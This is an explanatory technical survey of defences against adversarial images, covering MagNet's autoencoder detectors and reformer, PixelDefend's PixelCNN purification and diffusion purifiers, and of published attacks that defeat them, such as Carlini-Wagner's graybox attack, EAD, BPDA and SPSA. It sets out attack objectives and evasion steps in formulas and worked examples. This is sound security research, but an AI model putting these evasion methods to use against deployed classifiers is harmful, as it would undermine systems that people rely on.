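The autoencoders are tiny. The CIFAR-10 one has three layers, each with at most three 3 × 3 filters, and it never shrinks the image. It has roughly 250 adjustable parameters, and each pixel of the copy depends only on a 7 × 7 patch of the original. A network like this can learn how neighbouring pixels usually relate, but not what a horse or a lorry looks like. Meng and Chen also trained it to remove random noise from its inputs. On CIFAR-10 it therefore probably measures something closer to local smoothness than to distance from the surface of natural photographs.

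### Comparing predictions on the image and its copy

Reconstruction error works poorly for detecting adversarial images with very small changes, because the autoencoder copies them almost as well as normal images. To catch such small changes, Meng and Chen added a detector that compares the classifier's prediction on the image, f(x), with its prediction on the autoencoder's copy, f(ae(x)). This is close to feature squeezing, with an autoencoder in place of the squeezer.

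The detector measures the difference between the two lists of probabilities, P and Q, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \parallel M), \quad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel M) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{M(i)}$$

M is the average of the two lists, and D_KL measures how far each list differs from M. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical lists and about 0.693 for lists whose probability falls entirely on different classes.

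Used directly, this measure misses a good deal. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which pushes the leading class almost to 1 as soon as its lead is large. Beyond that point, even a big change in the lead hardly alters the probabilities. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits l by a temperature T before converting them:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(l)_i = \frac{\exp(l_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j / T)}$$

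For example, suppose a two-class classifier gives an image the logits (30, 10) and the autoencoder's copy the logits (20, 10). The gap between the logits has halved, which is a warning sign, but at the usual softmax temperature of 1 the class probabilities barely change.

| Temperature | Leading class, image | Leading class, copy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 | 0.00002 |
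| T = 10 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.018 |

The higher temperature makes the divergence about a thousand times larger. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen used two of these detectors, one at temperature 10 and one at 40, with a false alarm limit of 1%. The lower temperature worked better against attacks with a low confidence parameter κ, and the higher one worked better against attacks with a high κ, which have the largest logit leads. They left these detectors out on MNIST because reconstruction error alone worked very well there.

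### Repairing what passes

If any detector flags an image, MagNet rejects it. Otherwise the reformer makes a copy, and the classifier labels the copy instead of the original. A good reformer should keep the labels of normal images the same and remove most of an attacker's change.

Meng and Chen considered a simpler reformer that adds random noise to the image to try to disrupt the attack. They rejected it because noise alters normal and adversarial images indiscriminately. An autoencoder has at least learned which changes make an image more like normal images.

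### Results against static attacks

Meng and Chen's main tests used static, untargeted attacks. They consider untargeted attacks harder to defend against. The table shows the share of correct decisions without and with MagNet. Where it gives two budgets, the first is for MNIST and the second for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ of 0.005 / 0.025 | 96.8% → 100% | 46.0% → 99.9% |
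| FGSM, L∞ of 0.010 / 0.050 | 91.1% → 100% | 40.5% → 100% |
| BIM, L∞ of 0.005 / 0.010 | 95.2% → 100% | 28.6% → 96.0% |
| BIM, L∞ of 0.010 / 0.025 | 72.0% → 100% | 11.1% → 99.9% |
| BIM, L2 of 0.5 / 0.25 | 86.7% → 99.2% | 18.4% → 76.3% |
| BIM, L2 of 1.0 / 0.50 | 76.6% → 100% | 6.6% → 83.3% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 19.1% → 99.4% | 4.5% → 93.4% |
| CW, L2 | 0% → 99.5% | 0% → 93.7% |
| CW, L∞ | 0% → 99.8% | 0% → 83.0% |
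| CW, L0 | 0% → 92.0% | 0% → 77.5% |

The improvement is most striking against the CW attacks, which had fooled the undefended classifier every time. The FGSM results on MNIST mean much less, because the perturbations were so small that the undefended classifier still got over 90% of the images right.

MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% for MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% for CIFAR-10. Rejected clean images count as errors in these figures. The false-alarm limits let the three CIFAR-10 detectors together reject at most 2.5% of the validation images, so the reformer probably caused part of the 3.8-point loss.

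Six of MagNet's ten CIFAR-10 results under attack are higher than its 86.8% on clean images, because rejecting an attacked image counts as correct even if the classifier would have mislabelled the original photograph. A detector that rejected every image would therefore score 100% under attack. The undefended classifier gets about one clean image in ten wrong, so a score of 100% against FGSM must include many rejections.

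This scoring is reasonable if the only goal is to avoid wrong labels, but a car's camera system still has to act when it gets no label.

### The dip at medium confidence

Meng and Chen also reported results for the detectors and the reformer separately, against the L2 version of the CW attack at many values of κ. At κ = 0, the image has only just crossed the boundary between classes, and the reformer's small correction is often enough to bring it back. At a high κ, the attack changes the image enough for the detectors to flag it. In between, the change can be too large for the reformer to undo but too small for the detectors to flag.

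Meng and Chen call this range a "window of opportunity" for the attacker. The dip was mild in their own tests, where MagNet made the right decision on more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images at every κ from 0 to 100, and on more than 99% of MNIST images at every κ from 0 to 40.

In *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018) found a much deeper one. They trained their own MagNet using the published design and ran the same attack on 1,000 images from each dataset.

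| κ | MNIST, correct decisions | CIFAR-10, correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 48.0% |
| 30 | 96.2% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 72.3% |
| 60 | Not tested | 89.6% |
| 80 | Not tested | 97.3% |

An attacker can choose κ, so the lowest figure in each column is a better measure of MagNet's security than the average. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with no knowledge of MagNet could set κ to 20 and succeed about half the time.

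It isn't clear why these results are so much worse than the originals. The CIFAR-10 classifier was weaker, with 86.91% accuracy on clean images compared with 90.6%, but that doesn't seem enough to explain a drop from above 80% to 48%. A team with some of the same members reports in a companion paper that it couldn't reproduce the original results, even with the published training settings.

### Choosing an autoencoder at random

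Meng and Chen admit that MagNet fails if the attacker knows its parameters. The attacker can then treat the reformer and classifier together as one longer classifier, and the usual attacks work on it. When Meng and Chen ran the CW attack through their reformer, every resulting image fooled it. They argue that any defence short of a perfect classifier has this problem, so a defender should try to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than eliminate them.

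MagNet's defense against graybox attackers, who don't know its parameters, borrows from cryptography, where an attacker may know the cipher but not the key. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each device, session or image.

Random choice is useless if the autoencoders all behave alike, so the training loss rewards them for differing:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\Big(ae_i(x), \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} ae_j(x)\Big)$$

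MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum trains each of the n autoencoders to copy its input accurately. The second measures how far each copy is from the average copy, and the minus sign means that training rewards larger distances. A larger α produces more varied autoencoders but worse copies.

Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, first separately for three passes through the data and then together for ten, with α = 0.2. They attacked each in turn and tested the resulting images on all eight. Accuracy was between 0% and 0.1% when the defender used the autoencoder that the attacker had targeted, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when the defender used any other. When the defender chose one at random, accuracy was about 81%.

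That 81% is almost entirely a matter of counting. The defender avoids the targeted autoencoder seven times in eight, and accuracy is then about 92.5%:

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 92.5\% + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0\% \approx 81\%$$

By the same arithmetic, 100 autoencoders would give about 91.6%. But if the defender draws a new autoencoder for every submission, an attacker who submits the same image ten times will encounter the targeted autoencoder at least once with a probability of 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%.

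The test was also easier for the defence than it looks. The published CW attack works on a single network, but MagNet has several that decide separately, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors. They then set κ to 0, because they judged that high-confidence attacks would be unfair without the detectors MagNet relies on to stop them. There is little reason to expect images made at that setting to fool a different network, and Meng and Chen themselves note that high-confidence examples transfer better.

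The defence also depends on Meng and Chen's assumption that an attacker can't feasibly find one image that fools all the autoencoders. The experiment didn't test this, because every attack targeted just one autoencoder.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, challenged this assumption while keeping to the graybox setting. The attacker trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that would fool all of them, hoping the same images would also fool the defender's 16.

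The attack extends the L2 version of CW, with R_j for the attacker's reformers and D_j for the scores of the attacker's detectors. It minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\, -\kappa\Big) + d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

The first two terms work as in CW, except that the classifier must score the target class t highest on every reformer's reconstruction of the image. The third term falls to zero once every detector's score is below its threshold τ_j. The search adjusts the weights c and d together.

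Carlini and Wagner made two choices that help the images work on networks the attacker has never seen. They set κ to 1, which requires the wrong class to win by a small margin. They also made the attacker's own detectors stricter than the defender's, with thresholds that flag 1% of normal images instead of 0.1%. An image that passes the stricter detectors has some margin on the defender's.

They tested the first 1,000 images of each test set, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target.

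| Dataset | Defence | Success rate | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet stopped almost none of the attacks, though it forced the attacker to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. These were targeted attacks, which are harder than the untargeted ones in Meng and Chen's tests. Carlini and Wagner also didn't tune the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and they expect that tuning would make the changes smaller.

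The comparison has some limits. Meng and Chen's public code didn't include the CIFAR-10 version, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it from the paper's description. They also don't mention the training term that rewards autoencoders for differing, so their 16 autoencoders may have been more alike than Meng and Chen intended. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that secret parameters protect MagNet. Autoencoders that learn the same task from the same data seem to share weaknesses, and an image that fools 32 of them will usually fool a new one too.

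Carlini and Wagner attacked a similar defence, APE-GAN, in the same paper. It also repairs images before classification, but its repairing network is trained as part of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. An attack through the repairing network succeeded every time. The adversarial images were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the "repaired" versions were at 5.8, so an attacker who takes the repair into account can make it add to the distortion. The paper doesn't report these distances for MagNet's reformer.

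They recommend that anyone who claims security in a graybox setting test with attacks on a local copy of the defence. Meng and Chen had done a limited version of this, with one autoencoder at a time and no detectors.

### An attack that doesn't know about MagNet

Carlini and Wagner's attack left open whether MagNet would stop attackers who didn't know it was there. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this case, which Meng and Chen call "blackbox", in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*.

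They used EAD, the variant of CW that Sharma and Chen also used against feature squeezing. The weight β in its objective sets the strength of the L1 penalty:

$$c \cdot f(x') + \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert x' - x \rVert_1$$

In this formula, f is the same misclassification term as in CW, and with β = 0 the two attacks are identical. After each gradient step, EAD resets every pixel change of β or less to zero and shrinks the larger ones by β. With β = 0.1, changes of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.6 become 0, 0 and 0.5. EAD therefore changes fewer pixels, choosing those that matter most to the classifier.

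Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and tried many values of κ. An attack succeeded if MagNet neither flagged the image nor labelled it correctly. At the best setting for each attack, CW succeeded on 10% of MNIST images and 52% of CIFAR-10 images, while EAD succeeded on 90.2% and 79.8%, respectively.

Medium values of κ were again the most damaging. In Hsu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, MagNet made the correct decision against one version of EAD 78.1% of the time at κ = 0, 9.7% at κ = 15 and 33.1% at κ = 40.

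Lu and colleagues also built stronger versions of MagNet, following suggestions from Meng. They added the two divergence detectors to the MNIST version, which normally lacks them, and increased the number of filters in the autoencoders' layers from 3 to 256. The table gives EAD's best success rate against each version and the accuracy on clean images.

| Version of MagNet | MNIST, EAD success | MNIST, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, EAD success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy |
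|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 99.13% | 79.8% | 83.33% |
| With divergence detectors | 55.6% | 97.75% | Part of the default | Part of the default |
| With 256 filters | 94.3% | 99.24% | 93.7% | 83.40% |
| With both | 66.3% | 97.55% | Not tested | Not tested |

The divergence detectors helped most, though EAD still succeeded more than half the time and clean accuracy fell by over a percentage point. Larger autoencoders improved the defence against CW but made it worse against EAD on both datasets, so testing only against CW would have been misleading. Training the autoencoders to minimise the L1 error instead of the squared error didn't help against EAD either.

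Hsu and colleagues tried another detector, which estimates how much information the classifier's prediction on an image shares with its prediction on the autoencoder's copy, and flags the image if they share too little. At κ = 15 on MNIST, this raised MagNet's rate of correct decisions against EAD from 9.7% to 41.8%. On CIFAR-10, it added at most about four percentage points against any of the attacks.

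EAD needs larger changes than CW by the L2 measure. The average L2 distance of the successful images was 2.80 on MNIST, compared with 1.48 for CW, and 0.81 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.13. Lu and colleagues judge that the images still look similar to the originals. Their published L1 distances for EAD on MNIST can't be used to compare the size of the changes, because they are smaller than the L2 distances for the same images. An L1 distance can't be smaller than the corresponding L2 distance, so the values must contain an error or use a different scale.

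Knowing the defence still helps an attacker. Carlini and Wagner succeeded more often than Lu and colleagues, with smaller average L2 distances, even though they had to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and attack settings differed. Meng and Chen had conceded only that MagNet fails when the attacker knows its parameters, but Carlini and Wagner broke it without them, and Lu and colleagues got most of their images past a retrained copy without using any knowledge of MagNet.

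### MagNet in later work

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that MagNet is effective against blackbox and graybox attacks, and doesn't mention Carlini and Wagner's attack. Wiyatno and colleagues had already listed MagNet as a defence that attackers can get around.

Other researchers kept the idea of repair but changed the network that does it. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, describe MagNet as the defence closest to their own. Their method trains a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image. Given a suspicious input, it searches for the numbers z whose image G(z) comes closest to that input:

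$$\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

The classifier then labels G(z). An autoencoder copies its input in a single pass and can reproduce some of the attacker's change, while a generator can only output the kind of images it has learned to make. The search also makes it harder for an attacker to compute gradients through the defence, but this didn't make Defense-GAN secure, and Wiyatno and colleagues list it as circumventable too.

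Papers that use MagNet as a baseline often test only its detectors. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* runs them without the reformer and allows a false positive rate of 1% on MNIST, ten times Meng and Chen's limit for each detector. Xu and colleagues also measured MagNet's detection rates on their own adversarial images. Because these tests leave out the reformer, which handles small changes, their figures will usually be lower than Meng and Chen's figures for the detectors and reformer combined.

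*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), which proposes a rival detector, shows the effect. It compares detectors by AUC, which doesn't measure repair. MagNet did poorly against CW and EAD and better against FGSM and PGD. This fits MagNet's design, because CW and EAD look for small changes, and Meng and Chen rely on the reformer to handle those.

*Provable Adversarial Detection*, which also proposes a rival detector, reports a different pattern on CIFAR-10. MagNet distinguished clean from adversarial images with 81.0% accuracy for PGD and 56.7% for CW, but only 44.7% for FGSM, which Meng and Chen reported stopping almost completely. When the classifier was a vision transformer, a newer type of network, MagNet's F1 score was 0.02 or lower on all six attacks. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, so MagNet caught almost nothing. Meng and Chen designed and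 tuned their detectors for much older networks, and a team comparing its own method with a baseline has little reason to retune the baseline.

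## PixelDefend: scoring and purifying images with a generative model

MagNet scores an image by how well an autoencoder copies it. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) instead used a generative model that assigns every image a probability. They suspected that adversarial examples, although they look like ordinary photographs, are very improbable under the distribution of the training data. If so, the classifier was trained on almost no images like them, and its labels for them are unreliable.

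The paper uses a generative model both to detect adversarial images and to repair them. Like MagNet's autoencoders, the model is trained only on clean images. The detector flags images that have an unusually low probability under the model. PixelDefend, the repair method, searches close to the input for a more probable image and passes that image to the classifier. The paper calls this purification.

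### Scoring an image pixel by pixel

The generative model is a PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts an image one value at a time. It works through the image row by row and from left to right, with three values (red, green and blue) for each pixel of a colour image. At each position, it gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 255, based only on the values that came before. The probability of the whole image X is the product of the probabilities given to the values x₁, x₂ and so on that the image really contains:

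$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a tiny image has three values, and the network gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The image's probability is then 1/64. Real images have thousands of values and their probabilities are too small to handle comfortably, so researchers convert them to bits per dimension (BPD):

$$\mathrm{BPD}(X) = -\frac{\log_2 p(X)}{I \times J \times K}$$

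I and J are the image's height and width, and K is the number of colour channels. The tiny image needs 6 bits for its three values, or 2 BPD. A lower BPD means a more probable image. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 values would give every image 8 BPD, while Song and colleagues' PixelCNN averaged 3.0 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.7 on Fashion-MNIST.

A small difference in BPD means a huge difference in probability. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so adding 0.1 BPD makes it about 2³⁰⁷ times less probable. A PixelCNN can therefore detect changes too faint to see, because each altered value is slightly harder to predict from its neighbours and the effect accumulates over thousands of values.

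### From a probability to a p-value

A BPD of 3.6 means little by itself, because some ordinary photographs are much busier than others. The detector therefore ranks each input among the N training images. If T is the number of training images whose probability is no higher than the input's, then

$$p = \frac{T + 1}{N + 1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 249 of them are no more probable than the input, p is 250/50,001, or about 0.005, so only about one training image in 200 is as improbable as the input. A defender who flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less should get a false positive rate of about 5%.

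The formula comes from the permutation test in statistics. An image from the same distribution as the training images is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This assumes that the PixelCNN scores new images as it scores its training images, which may not hold if the network overfits. Song and colleagues checked this and found that the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly.

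### What the detector catches

Song and colleagues attacked a ResNet image classifier that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, using an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. For each attack, they plotted the detection rate against the false positive rate, with the training images as the legitimate inputs. The detector worked best on random noise, FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes. DeepFool and CW images were closer to normal, but their p-values still differed clearly from those of clean images.

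In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues repeated the test with a different PixelCNN and a PGD attack of the same size. Flagging every image that scored above 4.68 bits per dimension caught 99.7% of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%.

Low probability is an imperfect sign of attack because random noise also lowers an image's probability. Song and colleagues added a random whole number between −8 and 8 to every value in the 10,000 test images. Of the noisy images, 9,874 scored above 4.5 BPD, compared with 175 of the clean ones, but the ResNet's accuracy on the noisy images fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. A detector with a threshold of 4.5 BPD would therefore reject nearly every noisy image, even though the ResNet labelled most of them correctly.

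Song and colleagues reply that common classifiers tolerate noise by luck, and that nothing in the training data guarantees it. They describe a classifier that copies the ResNet below 4.5 BPD and guesses at random above it. By their calculation, it would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. Good accuracy on clean images therefore does not show how well a classifier handles improbable ones, and a cautious defender would reject them all. This policy is reasonable where a wrong label is much worse than no label, but it causes a false alarm on every grainy photograph.

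### Adversarial images with a high probability

All of these tests used static attacks. Uesato and colleagues also tried an adaptive one, which searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the PixelCNN finds probable. It minimises

$$J(x) + \lambda \cdot \ell(x)$$

J is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. The second term, ℓ, is the negative log-probability of the image under the PixelCNN, and λ sets the balance between the two. At the same threshold of 4.68 BPD, the detection rate fell from 99.7% to 0%. The PixelCNN assigned the adversarial images a higher probability than the natural images they came from.

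Adversarial examples don't have to be improbable. Ordinary attacks produce improbable images because their objective doesn't penalize low probability, and an attacker can add a term that does.

Song and colleagues noticed that a PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", meaning it helps find changes that make an image less probable, but not changes that make it more probable. The p-value has the same limitation, since only low values count as suspicious. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that quite unfamiliar images can receive probabilities too high to look suspicious. They trained Glow, another generative model that computes exact probabilities, on one dataset and scored images from another, such as SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

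| Glow trained on | BPD, test images from the same dataset | BPD, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A model trained only on pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) assigned far higher probability to pictures of house numbers (SVHN) than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. PixelCNNs behaved the same way on both pairs of datasets. The effect did not occur in reverse, when a Glow model was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. For a simplified form of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explain the difference by the mean and variance of the pixel values in the two datasets and the curvature of the model's probability function.

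A photograph of a house number would therefore outrank most of the CIFAR-10 training images and get a p-value near 1. The p-value detector would pass it to a classifier that has no correct label for it. Nalisnick and colleagues didn't test adversarial examples, and their results don't contradict Song and colleagues' measurements. But they show that a high probability isn't good evidence that an image resembles the training data. A defender could also flag p-values close to 1, which would catch many of the house numbers. But an attacker who can raise an image's probability at will could presumably avoid this by stopping in the middle of the range.

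### Purifying an image

PixelDefend doesn't reject suspicious images. It looks for the most probable image X* within a fixed distance of the input X:

$$\max_{X^*} \; p(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X^* - X \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

The limit ε_defend should be larger than the attacker's budget, so that purification can reach the original image, but small enough that the purified image still shows the same thing. Song and colleagues set it to 16 on CIFAR-10.

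The algorithm visits the values in the PixelCNN's usual order. Suppose it reaches a value of 120, which the limit of 16 allows it to change to anything from 104 to 136. The PixelCNN computes probabilities for all 256 possible values, given the part of the image already purified, and the algorithm picks the most probable value in the allowed range. If the neighbouring values are all around 127, it may well choose 127. If the most probable value overall is 140, which is out of range, it chooses the most probable value between 104 and 136.

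This method is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step without looking ahead, so it can miss the most probable image. Suppose an image has two values, and the first can be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The best second value has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. The greedy method chooses A and ends with a probability of 0.30, although starting with B would have given 0.36.

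Checking every candidate is impossible, because 33 options for each of 3,072 values give 33³⁰⁷² images. Song and colleagues first tried L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimiser that keeps each value within set limits. They attacked ten test images with FGSM and ran the optimiser from 100 random starting points for each. Most runs made the image less probable, which they attributed to the rugged shape of the PixelCNN's probability function. The greedy method reliably made images more probable, but they remained less probable than clean images. It purified 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card.

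The ruggedness seems to come from how this PixelCNN represents pixel values. It treats the 256 values as separate categories, so its design doesn't encode that 120 is close to 121. When Uesato and colleagues used a version that describes each value with a smooth curve, gradient descent easily raised the probability.

Purification also alters clean images, so Song and colleagues proposed an adaptive version that leaves an image alone if it is already probable enough. Their description appears to reverse the rule, because it sets ε_defend to zero when the image's probability is below a threshold, which would leave suspicious images untouched and change normal ones. The appendix gives the thresholds in bits per dimension (3.2 for CIFAR-10 and 1.8 for Fashion-MNIST), where a low number means a high probability, so they probably meant that the bits per dimension should be below the threshold.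 They chose these thresholds with the known attacks in mind and concede that the adaptive version is no longer independent of the attack.

### Results against static attacks

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8. The last column repeats each row's lowest accuracy under attack. VGG is another type of classifier. Unlike MagNet's figures, these don't count rejections as successes, because PixelDefend labels every image.

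| Classifier and defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, no defence | 92% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet, adversarial training with FGSM | 91% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet, adversarial training with BIM | 87% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| ResNet with PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% | 46% |
| VGG with PixelDefend | 82% | 62% | 61% | 76% | 79% | 61% |
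| ResNet, FGSM training and adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 70% | 70% | 81% | 80% | 70% |

PixelDefend alone raised the plain ResNet's accuracy on the strongest attack from 0% to 46% and reduced its clean accuracy by seven percentage points. The abstract reports a larger improvement on CIFAR-10, from 32% to 70%. The 32% is the accuracy of a ResNet with BIM adversarial training and no PixelDefend, and the 70% is that of a ResNet with FGSM adversarial training and adaptive PixelDefend. This compares the best defence without PixelDefend to the best with it, so it doesn't measure what PixelDefend adds to any one classifier.

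FGSM training and PixelDefend work well together, which is surprising because a network with FGSM training alone scored 0% on the strongest attack. Song and colleagues suggest that purified images still contain some of the attacker's change, which an adversarially trained network tolerates better.

With PixelDefend, the plain ResNet's accuracy on the strongest attack fell from 71% at an attack budget of 2 to 24% at a budget of 16, which is as large as ε_defend. Its accuracy on CW images was 78% at all three budgets. CW keeps its changes small, so it gains little from a larger budget and is a poor test of a defence that removes small changes.

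On Fashion-MNIST, with ε_defend set to 32, PixelDefend raised the plain ResNet's accuracy against the strongest attack from 0% to 83% at an attack budget of 8 and to 74% at a budget of 25.

### Why Song and colleagues expected adaptive attacks to fail

Song and colleagues also considered an adaptive attack on the purifier and classifier together and gave three pieces of evidence that this attack would be hard to carry out.

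PixelDefend reports a failed attempt to attack its own purification procedure. The attack unrolled every purification step into one long network and ran BIM through it, which took about ten hours for 100 images. The gradients vanished, and the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals. A gradient through many steps is a product of one factor per step, so if each of 3,072 steps shrank it by just 1%, only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it would remain.

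PixelDefend also cites the failure of L-BFGS-B. If gradients can't make an image more probable under the PixelCNN, an attacker who relies on gradients should struggle too. Finally, the PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately and share no parameters, so changes that make an image more probable have little to do with changes that make the classifier mislabel it. An attacker would have trouble finding a change that does both.

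### Approximating the missing gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around the vanishing gradients by never computing them. If g is the purifier and f the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)). A purifier is supposed to return almost the same image, so g(x) ≈ x. When an input value rises by 1, the purified value should therefore also rise by about 1, and the attacker can treat the purifier's derivative as 1:

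$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The left side is the gradient the attacker wants, at the current image x̂. The right side is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the purified image, which is easy to compute. The attack repeats the same few steps:

1. Purify the current image with the real PixelDefend.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image.
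3. Use that gradient to change the unpurified image, within the budget.

Suppose a pixel in the current image is 120 and PixelDefend changes it to 118. If the gradient at the purified image indicates that a higher value would raise the loss, the attacker changes 120 to 121 and purifies again. PixelDefend may undo this change, so single steps are often wrong, but the changes that survive purification accumulate over many steps.

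Athalye and colleagues call the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The first step must use the real purifier. When they used an approximation there too, the attack on PixelDefend was completely ineffective. If the approximation leaves the image unchanged, using it in both steps is the same as a static attack on the undefended classifier.

With an L∞ budget of 0.031, about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, BPDA lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9%. Song and colleagues had reported 46% for the plain ResNet at this budget. Athalye and colleagues also combined PixelDefend with Madry and colleagues' adversarial training and found it no more robust than the adversarial training alone. They didn't test the combination that produced the 70% figure, FGSM training with the adaptive version of PixelDefend.

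None of the three arguments applies to this attack. Vanishing gradients don't matter because the attack never sends a gradient through the purifier. Each step needs one purification and one ordinary gradient, so at Song and colleagues' speed, 100 steps would take about half a minute per image, compared with six minutes for their failed attempt. The difficulty of maximising the PixelCNN's probability doesn't matter either, since the attacker isn't trying to do that. Finally, the attacker only has to make the classifier mislabel the purified image, rather than fool two separate models, because PixelDefend accepts every image.

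Athalye and colleagues used a newer model, PixelCNN++, because a trained copy was available, and converted its output to probabilities for the 256 possible pixel values. Their defence was therefore similar to the original but not identical.

In the same paper, Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces an input with the closest image its generator can make. On MNIST, they found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs. A perfect purifier would return these images unchanged, because the generator can already make them. Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and altered them, so Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. Adversarial images among the generator's outputs are a deeper problem for purification than a missing gradient, because a better generative model wouldn't solve it.

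### A test without gradients

Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend with an attack that uses no gradients. SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates the right direction by trial and error. It picks a random pattern v that pushes each pixel up or down by the same amount δ, runs the whole defended system on the image with the pattern added and with it subtracted, and compares the results:

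$$g = \frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta} \, v$$

Suppose the image has two pixels, and the pattern v raises the first by δ = 1 and lowers the second by the same amount. If the correct class's lead J is 2.0 with the pattern added and 2.4 with it subtracted, then the gradient estimate g is (−0.2, 0.2). The attacker moves against g, raising the first pixel and lowering the second. For an image with thousands of pixels, one random pattern gives a very rough estimate, so SPSA averages over many patterns before each step.

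Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA, at a budget of 8, cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%. Accuracy had been 75% against FGSM images made for the undefended classifier, the strongest of the original attacks in their tests. They used their faster purifier based on gradient descent instead of the greedy algorithm, and acknowledge that exact figures may differ as a result. SPSA also needs many purifications, and they note that a longer search might find more adversarial examples.

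Both teams attacked modified copies of PixelDefend, but they changed different parts of it, used unrelated attacks and reduced its accuracy to almost the same level. The collapse is therefore unlikely to have come from a quirk in either copy.

### Diffusion models as purifiers

Later researchers kept purification and replaced the PixelCNN with stronger generative models. The most influential version is DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. DiffPure first adds noise to the input x and then lets the diffusion model remove it:

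$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha} \, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha} \, \varepsilon$$

Here ε is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t* rises. When α = 0.9, the formula multiplies the image by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32. That noise is several times larger than a typical adversarial perturbation of 8/255 and should mask it.

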